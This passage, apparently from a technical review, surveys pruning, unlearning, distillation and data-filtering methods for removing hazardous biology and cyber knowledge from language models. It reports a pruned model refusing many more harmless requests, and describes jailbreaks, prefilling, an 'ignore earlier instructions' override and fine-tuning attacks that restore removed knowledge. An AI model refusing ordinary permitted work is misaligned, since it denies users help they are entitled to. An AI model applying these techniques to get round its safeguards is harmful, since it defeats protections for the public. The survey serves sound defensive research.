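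The comparison counts only the data used after the general model was trained. The distilled students started from random weights, while the pruned model kept much of what Llama had learned in pretraining. Pruning therefore saves data for a developer who already has a suitable general model. For scoping, though, keeping that earlier learning is a drawback, as it is for students that start from the teacher's weights. The researchers called the result tentative because they had not tuned the training settings for each model size.

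A further test casts doubt on how selective the pruning was. When Michaud and colleagues deleted components at random, the model was worse at first than one pruned by score, but retraining closed the gap. With half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream entries removed, the model pruned by score returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps. The randomly pruned model's loss was then 1.301. Scoring evidently did not identify a set of neurons that the model needed for Python. If a random half of the neurons works as well for Python as the half chosen by score, there is little reason to expect the chosen half to contain less knowledge of virology.

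The researchers tested the pruned language models only on Python. They acknowledged this gap, which also applies to the digit networks. Heavy pruning followed by retraining on one subject may well damage a model's abilities in others, as Casper expected, but this experiment does not measure the damage or how easily someone could repair it.

### Why skills share components

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, whether or not the network stores programming and biology in separate groups of neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, have found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a pattern of activity across many neurons for each feature. A feature is anything the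 network tracks, such as whether a text is about cooking.

For example, two neurons can represent three subjects:

| Subject | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Python | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Virology | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect Python by multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in the Python row and adding the results. The sum is about 1 when the text concerns Python and about −0.5 when it concerns either of the other subjects. If the layer ignores negative values, this works well as long as the subjects rarely appear together.

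A developer who wants to delete virology but keep Python cannot do so by deleting either neuron. Deleting neuron A removes cooking, but neuron B still distinguishes Python from virology. Deleting neuron B leaves Python and virology with the same value, −0.5, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The same problem arises in a large model wherever two features use overlapping sets of neurons.

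Michaud and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether narrow models can match general ones. If a general model's competence comes from many specialized mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to transfer only the ones a task needs. If it comes mostly from a single general algorithm, there may be no separate ability, such as coding, to extract.

### Pruning for safety

A developer can also look for the components behind a particular kind of harmful output and delete those, instead of keeping only the components that a task needs. This is a blacklist in Casper's sense. Developers usually delete individual weights, which allows finer cuts than deleting whole neurons.

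Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used this approach on chat models. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work. The researchers proposed that some subnetworks are responsible for unsafe answers and that deleting them would leave a safer model. Their method has four stages:

1. They ask the model many questions and use an automatic classifier to sort its answers into safe and unsafe. They group similar answers and keep 32 representative examples of each kind, cut to 50 tokens.
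2. They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activity that reaches it while the model writes an answer. This needs no gradients, so it runs on modest hardware.
3. They divide each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones. The weights with the highest ratios show which parts of the model are unusually active in unsafe answers.
4. They delete 10% of the weights in one part of the model, recalculate the scores and repeat until they have removed about 3% of all weights. A more thorough version follows several sequences of deletions at once and keeps those that make unsafe answers less likely while preserving safe ones.

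On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion weights, the thorough version had these effects:

| Measure | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 22.8% | 1.17% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 55.7% | 93.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| Usefulness of ordinary answers, out of 10 | 8.07 | 7.13 |

Deleting 3% of the weights in a single pass worked much worse, leaving 11.2% of answers unsafe and cutting usefulness to 2.70. The gradual method also cut the success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, from 54.0% to 21.8%. But on a version of Llama 3 that had lost the effects of its safety training through fine-tuning, PAIR still succeeded 43.0% of the time after pruning.

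Pruning seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than it removed knowledge. Si and colleagues found that the pruned model processed unsafe prompts almost exactly as before, but gave a lower probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and a higher one to phrases such as "I cannot provide". It also became less likely to produce some dangerous terms, such as "nitroglycerin". The researchers tested the model only with prompts and did not fine-tune it on harmful material, so they could not establish whether it had lost its knowledge of explosives. The sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests also suggests that pruning made the model more cautious overall.

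Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated refusal from the ability to write a harmful answer. They calculated the same product of weight and slope as the gradient estimate above, using harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of the model, but kept its sign, which shows whether a weight helps or hinders producing the harmful answer. They then deleted the weights that helped, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

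This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful answers became much rarer and general abilities mostly survived, though instruction-following suffered most. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned model often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the improvement was not just extra refusal. Weights identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which suggests that the model uses some shared mechanism to comply with harmful requests of any kind.

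The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of these only looked like dangerous instructions and had no usable content. In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual knowledge and could not separate it from the model's other abilities, which is more discouraging for scoping.

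The difference may come from safety training. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful compliance was much easier to separate in models trained to prefer safe answers than in the pretrained models they came from. Across a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the separation persisted with refusal disabled only from the preference-training stage onward. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lacks explicit safety training, showed no separation once the researchers disabled refusal. Much of the improvement that Si and colleagues measured on a model of that name may therefore have come from refusal, though the two teams used different pruning methods. Safety training seems to create a compact mechanism that pruning can target, but nothing comparable concentrates a model's knowledge of virology in a few thousand weights.

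### What returns after pruning

A pruned network can relearn a skill after losing the neurons most associated with it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) trained small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names and deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, the score for labelling all names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the score had recovered to 0.915.

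Neurons that responded strongly to place names had been most common in DistilBERT's last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that began responding to place names had previously responded to something similar. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining. Lo and colleagues suggested that such neurons were primed to learn the concept of place names.

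The experiment cannot show how much of the concept survived, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the network may have relearned them. The ranking was also not always good at finding important neurons. In DistilGPT2, deleting the top-ranked half lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

*Distance Is Not Enough*, by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), tests recovery more carefully. The method it introduces, Forget-Retain Pruning, looks for weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. For the weight W that connects input j to a neuron, the importance to the forget set is

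F = |W| · a_f / a_r

where a_f and a_r measure how active input j is on the forget set and the retain set. Swapping the two gives the importance to the retain set. The method ranks the weights leading into each neuron, favouring those with high forget importance, low retain importance and large size, and deletes the highest-ranked ones.

The reason for this choice is that fine-tuning updates each weight in proportion to the activity of its input. If an input is inactive on the retain set, fine-tuning on retain data cannot change the weights attached to it, so any that were deleted stay at zero. The protection weakens when an attacker has examples from the forget set, because those make the input active again.

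Chen and colleagues tested the method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. They compared it with RMU and Selective Pruning, an earlier method that deletes whole neurons, and then fine-tuned each resulting model on retain data.

| Model | Cybersecurity score after unlearning | Cybersecurity score after fine-tuning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
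| Original | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The RMU model regained about 70% of the points it had lost, without any training on cybersecurity. Neither pruned model regained any. But the Forget-Retain Pruning model lost 12 points on general knowledge, and its cybersecurity score was still well above guessing.

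The harder test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. The attacker could also train on the forgotten material, and the researchers had an oracle model for comparison. They scored how much of the forgotten text each model could reproduce, from 0 to 1. With a model of three billion weights, this fine-tuning raised the oracle's score from 0.064 to 0.082, the RMU model's from 0.054 to 0.755, and the most heavily pruned model's from 0.068 to 0.147.

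The pruned model therefore gained about four times as much as the oracle, which suggests that traces of the material remained, but it recovered far less than the RMU model. This smaller recovery may be because a damaged model learns more slowly, as the pruned model's general usefulness had fallen to 0.499, compared with 0.658 for the oracle. Facts from a short fine-tuning run may also be easier to remove than subjects that appear throughout the pretraining data.

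### Removing whole experts

Some language models are built from separable parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per token, plus one that is always active. If a few experts handled most of the hazardous biology, a developer could delete them and leave the rest unchanged.

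Ordinary training does not divide knowledge among experts so neatly. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces REX, a method that moves the knowledge before deleting anything. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the router selects much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones, while extra penalties train the router to send each kind of text to the right experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains. Other methods, covered later, confine knowledge to chosen parts of the model from the start of pretraining.

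On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, not far above guessing. Putting the new experts back raised the score to 80.8%, which is good evidence that they held most of the knowledge the rest of the cleaned model lacked. The MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models Jin and colleagues tested, more than half of the MMLU loss came from biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions.

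Deletion accounted for less of the drop in biology score in another model, Intern-S2. Removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup with RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Removing the same number of old experts at random left it at 78.9%. Much of the hazardous knowledge had stayed in the old experts or in parts that process every token, and the method relied on RMU to suppress it.

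Jin and colleagues also compared how well the removal lasted through ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens that excluded life-science material. On Qwen3.5, a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the biology questions, while the REX model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. On Intern-S2, the REX model rose back to 55.0%. Cybersecurity knowledge returned less, and the REX versions of both models finished at or below 30%.

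This comparison gives REX an important advantage. During fine-tuning, the new experts could absorb whatever the model learned about hazardous subjects, and the researchers then deleted them. A developer can do this before release. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so any further training changes the weights that remain, and an attacker would probably train on biology. The result is good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model without restoring most of the removed knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the released model would resist an attacker.

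## Unlearning first and distilling afterwards

Changing what a model outputs is much easier than changing what its weights contain. Distillation can avoid this problem because a student that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs. If a developer first trains the teacher to stop showing an unwanted ability, the student has little to copy it from. The developer can then release the student and keep the teacher private. A pruned model keeps many of the old weights and whatever knowledge they still encode.

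Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this approach on small models and found that it made relearning much slower. It required close to as much compute as training a new model. The evidence from larger models is weaker.

### Three ways to suppress an ability

Lee and colleagues prepared their teacher models with three common unlearning methods. Each method minimizes the sum of a loss on the forget set and a loss on the retain set.

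Gradient difference (GradDiff) uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over the text. It raises this on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Suppose the museum from the earlier example puts the sentence "The museum keeps its store in York" in the forget set, and the model gives York a probability of 0.867. The cross-entropy for that word is −ln 0.867, or 0.14. GradDiff lowers the probability, which raises the cross-entropy to 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

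Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) has a definite target, which is for the model to consider every token equally likely on the forget set:

L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform is a KL divergence that measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. With a vocabulary of three words, training would bring the probability of "York" to one third and then stop changing it.

RMU works on the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ the original model's activations on the same text, u a random direction and c a number that sets the target's size. In simplified form, the loss is

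L = ‖h − cu‖² on the forget set + ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

On forget text, the later layers therefore receive a signal that has little to do with the input.

These methods can suppress an ability quickly. One of the models in the study knew English and Korean, and 100 steps of MaxEnt raised its cross-entropy on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give 12.45. GradDiff raised the cross-entropy to 35.1 on Korean, far worse than guessing, and to 5.08 on English. Judging by these outputs alone, both unlearned versions of the model had lost their Korean.

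### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Unlearning might fail simply because methods such as these only roughly imitate a model that never learned the subject. To find out whether a better imitation would solve the problem, Lee and colleagues gave unlearning the best possible target:

1. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean.
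2. They trained an oracle model with the same architecture on English alone.
3. They prepared two students, one with the reference model's weights and one with random weights.
4. They trained both students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on English and Korean text, until the KL divergence was close to zero.
5. They fine-tuned the oracle and both students on about eight million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and recorded the best result an attacker could get at each stage.

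The student that began with the reference model's weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that began with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. All three had given nearly the same outputs before the fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what the weights still contained.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 300 million weights that had learned arithmetic. Even the oracle, which had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division, reached about 50% accuracy on the two operations it hadn't learned under the strongest fine-tuning attack.

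A network with two weights can show why old weights make relearning faster. Its output is a × b, where b represents the machinery for processing Korean and a represents the connection from that machinery to the output. The trained network has a = 0.5 and b = 2, so its output is 1. The oracle's output is 0. Every training step changes each weight by 0.1 times the error times the other weight, where the error is the target minus the output.

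Training the network to match the oracle brings a down to 0 but lowers b only to 1.92. The error is then zero, so nothing pushes b any lower. An attacker who now trains the network to output 1 again makes rapid progress:

| Starting point for the attacker | a | b | Output at the start | Output after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, trained to match the oracle | 0 | 1.92 | 0 | 0.91 |
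| Small random weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The same thing can happen in a real network, which is far more complicated. Training on outputs stops changing the weights once the outputs are right, even if most of the underlying mechanism remains. The student with the old weights already matched the oracle almost perfectly, so closer imitation would not have helped.

### Giving the student new weights

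Developers don't normally have an oracle model, and anyone who did could just release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They applied GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the reference model, then trained a randomly initialized student of the same size to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the original pretraining text.

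The distillation text still included Korean. A teacher treated with MaxEnt gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities at each position in a Korean passage, so the student learns to do the same. Unlearning is meant to change the teacher's predictions, which filtering the distillation text does not do.

The distilled students relearned Korean and arithmetic much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. However, a student can inherit both the damage that unlearning does and the knowledge that it fails to remove. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt produced a better teacher (80% and 1.3%), and its student was more resistant to relearning.

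A teacher can also seem to have forgotten more than it has. Proud and Fram (*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) used RMU to make models worse at completing statements about geography. But when they asked the most deeply edited models whether each of several candidate answers was correct, the probability of "yes" was highest for the true answer for every fact tested. A teacher like this might pass the facts on if the distillation text included similar questions. A developer therefore needs to check the teacher's predictions on many kinds of text before distilling it.

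Unlearn-and-Distill needs few labels. The forget and retain sets amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation text needed no labels. Data filtering, the usual baseline, requires a decision about every document, but a developer could train a classifier on a small labelled sample and have it sort the rest, so the saving may be smaller than it seems. A clearer advantage is that the developer can test and adjust the unlearned teacher before distilling it. With filtering, the developer finds out what the model lacks only after training it.

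The distillation takes a lot of compute. The students in these experiments trained for as many steps as the models they replaced. However, the original models had unusually short pretraining, so distilling a commercial model may take less compute relative to its pretraining.

### Mixing old weights with noise

Lee and colleagues then looked for a cheaper compromise between keeping the old weights and discarding them all. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged version. The damage follows this formula:

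θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

Here θ_old is a weight in the unlearned model and N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α (from 0 to 1) sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise.

Suppose a weight has an old value of 0.50 and its noise value is 0.30. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new value is

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.200 + 0.018 = 0.218

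Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and very little comes from the noise. If α and β are both 1, the old weight disappears and the new value is 0.30, so the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

The researchers distilled each damaged model until it had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had gone through the whole pretraining corpus once. Raising α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. For Korean, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. β mattered much less.

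Robustness was measured on a scale from 0 (unlearning alone) to 1 (a model retrained on perfectly filtered data). At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the retrained model with 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining took. Reaching about half that robustness took roughly 30%. Both figures are far higher than for ordinary unlearning, which took at most a few hundred steps.

UNDO also resisted relearning better than earlier methods designed for that purpose. One, Sharpness-Aware Minimization, looks for weights that can be altered slightly without changing the model's outputs much. Another, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representation of the forget set. Both lost much of their effect after 500 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject, and UNDO kept more of its effect than either at every attack length tested.

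These experiments used abilities that are unusually easy to separate. English text rarely requires Korean, and the researchers generated their arithmetic problems from templates. Hazardous biology overlaps much more with the biology a developer would want to keep.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Preparing the teacher was difficult because the public forget and retain texts differ in many ways besides their subject, so a model could learn to tell them apart without losing the hazardous knowledge. The researchers therefore used another model, Gemini Flash, to turn both sets of texts into questions and answers with the same format, which removed most of the irrelevant differences.

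They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU and then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. The attacks varied the fine-tuning text, its format and the learning rate, and some also damaged the weights slightly before fine-tuning. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects compared with MaxEnt or RMU alone.

The UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. When the researchers took this loss into account, UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but it had no clear advantage because other methods offered a similar balance between resisting attacks and keeping general knowledge.

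The researchers attributed this to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the two trillion on which Google had trained the model. That was not enough to repair heavier damage:

| α | What a weight of 0.50 becomes | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.500 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 25% |

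Guessing would score 25%. In the smaller experiments, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's corpus would be 700 billion and 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used.

Their explanation is plausible, since the MMLU scores show that they could not use the settings that had worked best before. But nobody has shown that more distillation would have produced a clear advantage on WMDP. Hazardous knowledge may also be harder to separate from general knowledge than Korean is from English. If so, even a thorough distillation would start from a flawed teacher.

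### Can unlearning be both cheap and robust?

Bruce Lee generalizes from these experiments in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, where he suspects that no method can robustly remove an ability from a finished model with a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining. This is a personal essay, and he acknowledges that he has no formal proof.

He argues that training compresses a huge amount of text into weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities. Removing one ability therefore means changing all the structure that supports it, then rebuilding whatever else depended on that structure. The more structure has to change, the more compute this should take. A method that uses little compute changes the weights only slightly, which leaves most of the structure in place for an attacker to reconnect.

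He concludes from this that robustly removing an ability requires substantial damage to the model. The ability may survive that damage, so the developer must still repair the model by distillation and test whether the ability returns. He makes an exception for future sparse networks that researchers can fully interpret, and he accepts that suppression, which takes less effort, may be adequate when the danger is less severe.

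The oracle-matching experiment supports part of this argument by showing that training on outputs can leave an ability in the weights, even when the outputs are as good as they could be. It does not cover methods that change a model's internals more deliberately, and some of those have since produced better results.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against Bruce Lee's conclusion. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which a model's internal activations vary. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes to the minor components were more likely to survive relearning.

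Their simplified mathematical analysis predicts how much of a change the attacker will undo:

R = 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

R is the share of the change that relearning reverses, σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has a hundred times the variance of another. When the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the first, the formula gives only 2.3% for the second. Reaching 90% along the second would take a hundred times as many steps, and the researchers argue that even unlimited training might not reliably get there, because adjustments from different examples tend to cancel out along low-variance components.

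Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation and the dominant components before it calculates the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the minor components. It worked best when combined with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original direction, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes dominant components from each weight update.

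Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They made the model unlearn a full set of WMDP questions, fine-tuned it on 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They chose the two groups to share as little information as possible, so a model that had truly lost the knowledge should have improved little on the other 20%.

| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after attack | Biology, before → after attack | MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning | MMLU after biology unlearning |
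|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU. The full combination brought scores on both hazardous subjects close to chance and kept them fairly low after the attack, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that robust removal requires substantial damage. Much of the gain came from CIR, since adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack by less than a percentage point.

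The result does not settle the question. Without an oracle model for comparison, it is unclear how much a model that had never seen the material would have improved. The attacker trained on other benchmark questions, and someone with a large collection of relevant papers might do better. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that they focused on relearning and did not test jailbreaks or compressing the weights to lower precision, which can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge.

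Resistance to relearning also varies widely among methods that need less compute. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that GradDiff and similar methods generally withstood fine-tuning on the removed subject better than RMU did. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that a new method slowed relearning in image classifiers, but this result may not carry over to language models.

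Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, got results closer to what Bruce Lee would expect. They tested a range of existing methods on public models with up to eight billion weights, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. No method managed to remove the target ability, withstand attacks and leave neighbouring skills intact all at once. In one experiment they tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl without damaging its Python or Bash. Applying RMU to a single layer kept the damage within their limits in all five runs, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance each time. Editing every layer usually damaged Bash before it had removed enough Perl.

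They did not test MCU, so their results do not contradict those of Xiao and colleagues. The two studies also removed different things. The WMDP questions mostly test knowledge of particular facts, while programming in Perl is a skill that shares much with programming in other languages. If the difficulty of removal depends on how much structure has to change, as Bruce Lee argues, a limited body of facts could be fairly easy to remove even if a broad skill is not.

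### Distilling into the old weights

Several unlearning methods use distillation but start from the existing weights, which takes much less compute than training a new model. *UNDIAL* (2024) describes training a model on an altered version of its own predictions. For each token in the forget set, the developer subtracts a fixed amount γ from the model's original score for the correct token, then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities.

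Suppose the correct answer is York, and the model gives scores of 4 to York, 2 to Leeds and 0 to soup. Subtracting 4 from York's score lowers its probability from 87% to 11% and raises that of Leeds from 12% to 79%. Training towards these fixed probabilities avoids the instability of raising the cross-entropy without limit. But they still come from a model that has learned the answer, which *Unilogit* (2025) identifies as a drawback because such targets cannot get closer to the outputs of a model retrained without the material.

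*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer the main model away from the forget set as it generates text. Running all three is inconvenient, so the developer can distil their combined behaviour into the main model.

The teacher can also be an ordinary model instructed to avoid the unwanted subject, as in *DUET* (2026). The student learns to behave the same way without the instruction. The teacher itself was easy to defeat. With the instruction, it scored 4.5 on questions about Harry Potter, but this rose to 37.6 when a user told it to ignore earlier instructions, close to the 40.0 it scored without any instruction. The student was more robust because it had no instruction to ignore.

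*Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) extended this approach. A student trained to match only the teacher's most likely tokens may still give high scores to forbidden answers that the teacher does not favour. The method therefore compares the two models' scores on both the teacher's most likely tokens and the student's. On the Harry Potter test, it lowered the score for forgotten material from 32.1 to 2.7, while MMLU fell only from 60.8% to 59.2%. It also lowered the success rate of prefilling from 70.5% to 12.5%. In this attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

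These results are useful for hosted models, but Zhong and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the material. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that it would, since a student with the old weights relearned quickly even after matching a perfect teacher.

### What inherited weights save and what they carry

The closest test at a larger scale is in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It also kept the student's old weights, but used a better teacher, whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. The student was Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights that had already learned the subject. It wrote continuations of biology text, and training brought its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared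 it with a version of Zephyr treated with RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on mathematics | Average score on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr distilled from the filtered teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

The distilled model barely changed during fine-tuning, whereas the RMU model regained a good deal of the suppressed knowledge. The distilled model kept more general ability than its teacher but less than the RMU model, with an especially large gap in mathematics. This suggests that distillation from a suitable teacher can make suppression more durable even without new weights. The experiment does not replicate the work by Lee and colleagues, because the fine-tuning contained no biology. An attacker who wanted the knowledge back would train on the removed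 subject, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean.

Another experiment by Shang and colleagues, which tested willingness to answer harmful requests rather than knowledge, shows why this difference matters. The student learned to behave like its teacher but did not become as resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The teacher had learned from text rewritten for safety throughout its pretraining, while the student was an ordinary model of the same size, 1.7 billion weights, that kept its old weights. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, the student gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time, compared with 38.4% for a model with conventional safety training. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. When a fifth was harmful, the student no longer did better than the conventionally trained model, but the teacher's rate was still only 23.2%.

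Pruning raises a similar concern because it reuses the old weights to save data. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that those weights may retain an unwanted ability even when the model no longer shows it. Deleting components does more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, so a heavily pruned model may lose more of the ability, much as UNDO becomes more robust at higher values of α. The loss would depend on which weights the developer deletes and how many.

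Starting the student from new weights avoids this problem but gives up the saving. It also doesn't guarantee that the student will be free of the unwanted knowledge, since the teacher can pass on whatever still shows in its outputs. Bruce Lee also cites subliminal learning as a reason to start the student from different weights than the teacher's, although this does not always prevent it.

Unlearning first adds little work for a developer who already plans to distil into a small model that starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues regard this as the most practical use of their findings. Developers whose small models start from pretrained weights would have to filter the data used in that pretraining, start again from random weights or accept weaker protection.

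The complete method trains a student from random weights, and no one seems to have published a test of it on a model with billions of weights. Proud and Fram plan to try an intermediate approach that resets selected parts of a model's internal activity and then restores its harmless abilities by distilling from a filtered teacher. This could take much less compute than replacing every weight if the unwanted ability depends mainly on the parts they reset. So far, though, their attempts to locate knowledge inside a model have given no clear advantage over untargeted editing.

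## Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is never to train the model on it. Training never rewarded such a model for encoding the unwanted subject, so it has no dormant mechanism for an attacker to reconnect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the same reason for calling data filtering uniquely durable. Because an attacker has to teach such a model the subject from scratch, it is the standard for judging pruned and distilled models, and Lee and colleagues used models trained this way as their benchmark for both robustness and cost.

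This standard is easy to meet with Korean or with arithmetic problems generated from templates, because the researchers know which texts contain the subject. In a real training corpus, a filter has to find the hazardous text among hundreds of millions of documents, and its accuracy limits how close the trained model can come to a true oracle.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text from which they had tried to remove the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. Other open studies of such filtering had used models with two billion weights or fewer. The filter works in four steps:

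1. Build a blocklist. The researchers took about 15,000 of the scientific papers that WMDP's creators had collected as hazardous. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out terms that rarely appear in general text and then confirmed that each was relevant to biological risk. The final list has 6,178 terms, from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".
2. Search every document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data. This is a plain text search, which costs very little, and it clears about 92% of the corpus.
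3. Classify the rest. A much smaller language model, ModernBERT-Large, estimates the probability that a document contains hazardous knowledge. This step is meant to rescue harmless pages, such as public health advice.
4. Remove any document in which the estimate for some passage exceeds about 1%.

The researchers set such a low threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. With a threshold of 50%, the same filter would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase of training. For some models, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in that phase.

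Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The models given filtered data trained on some of their text more than once, so that every model trained for the same length of time.

| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
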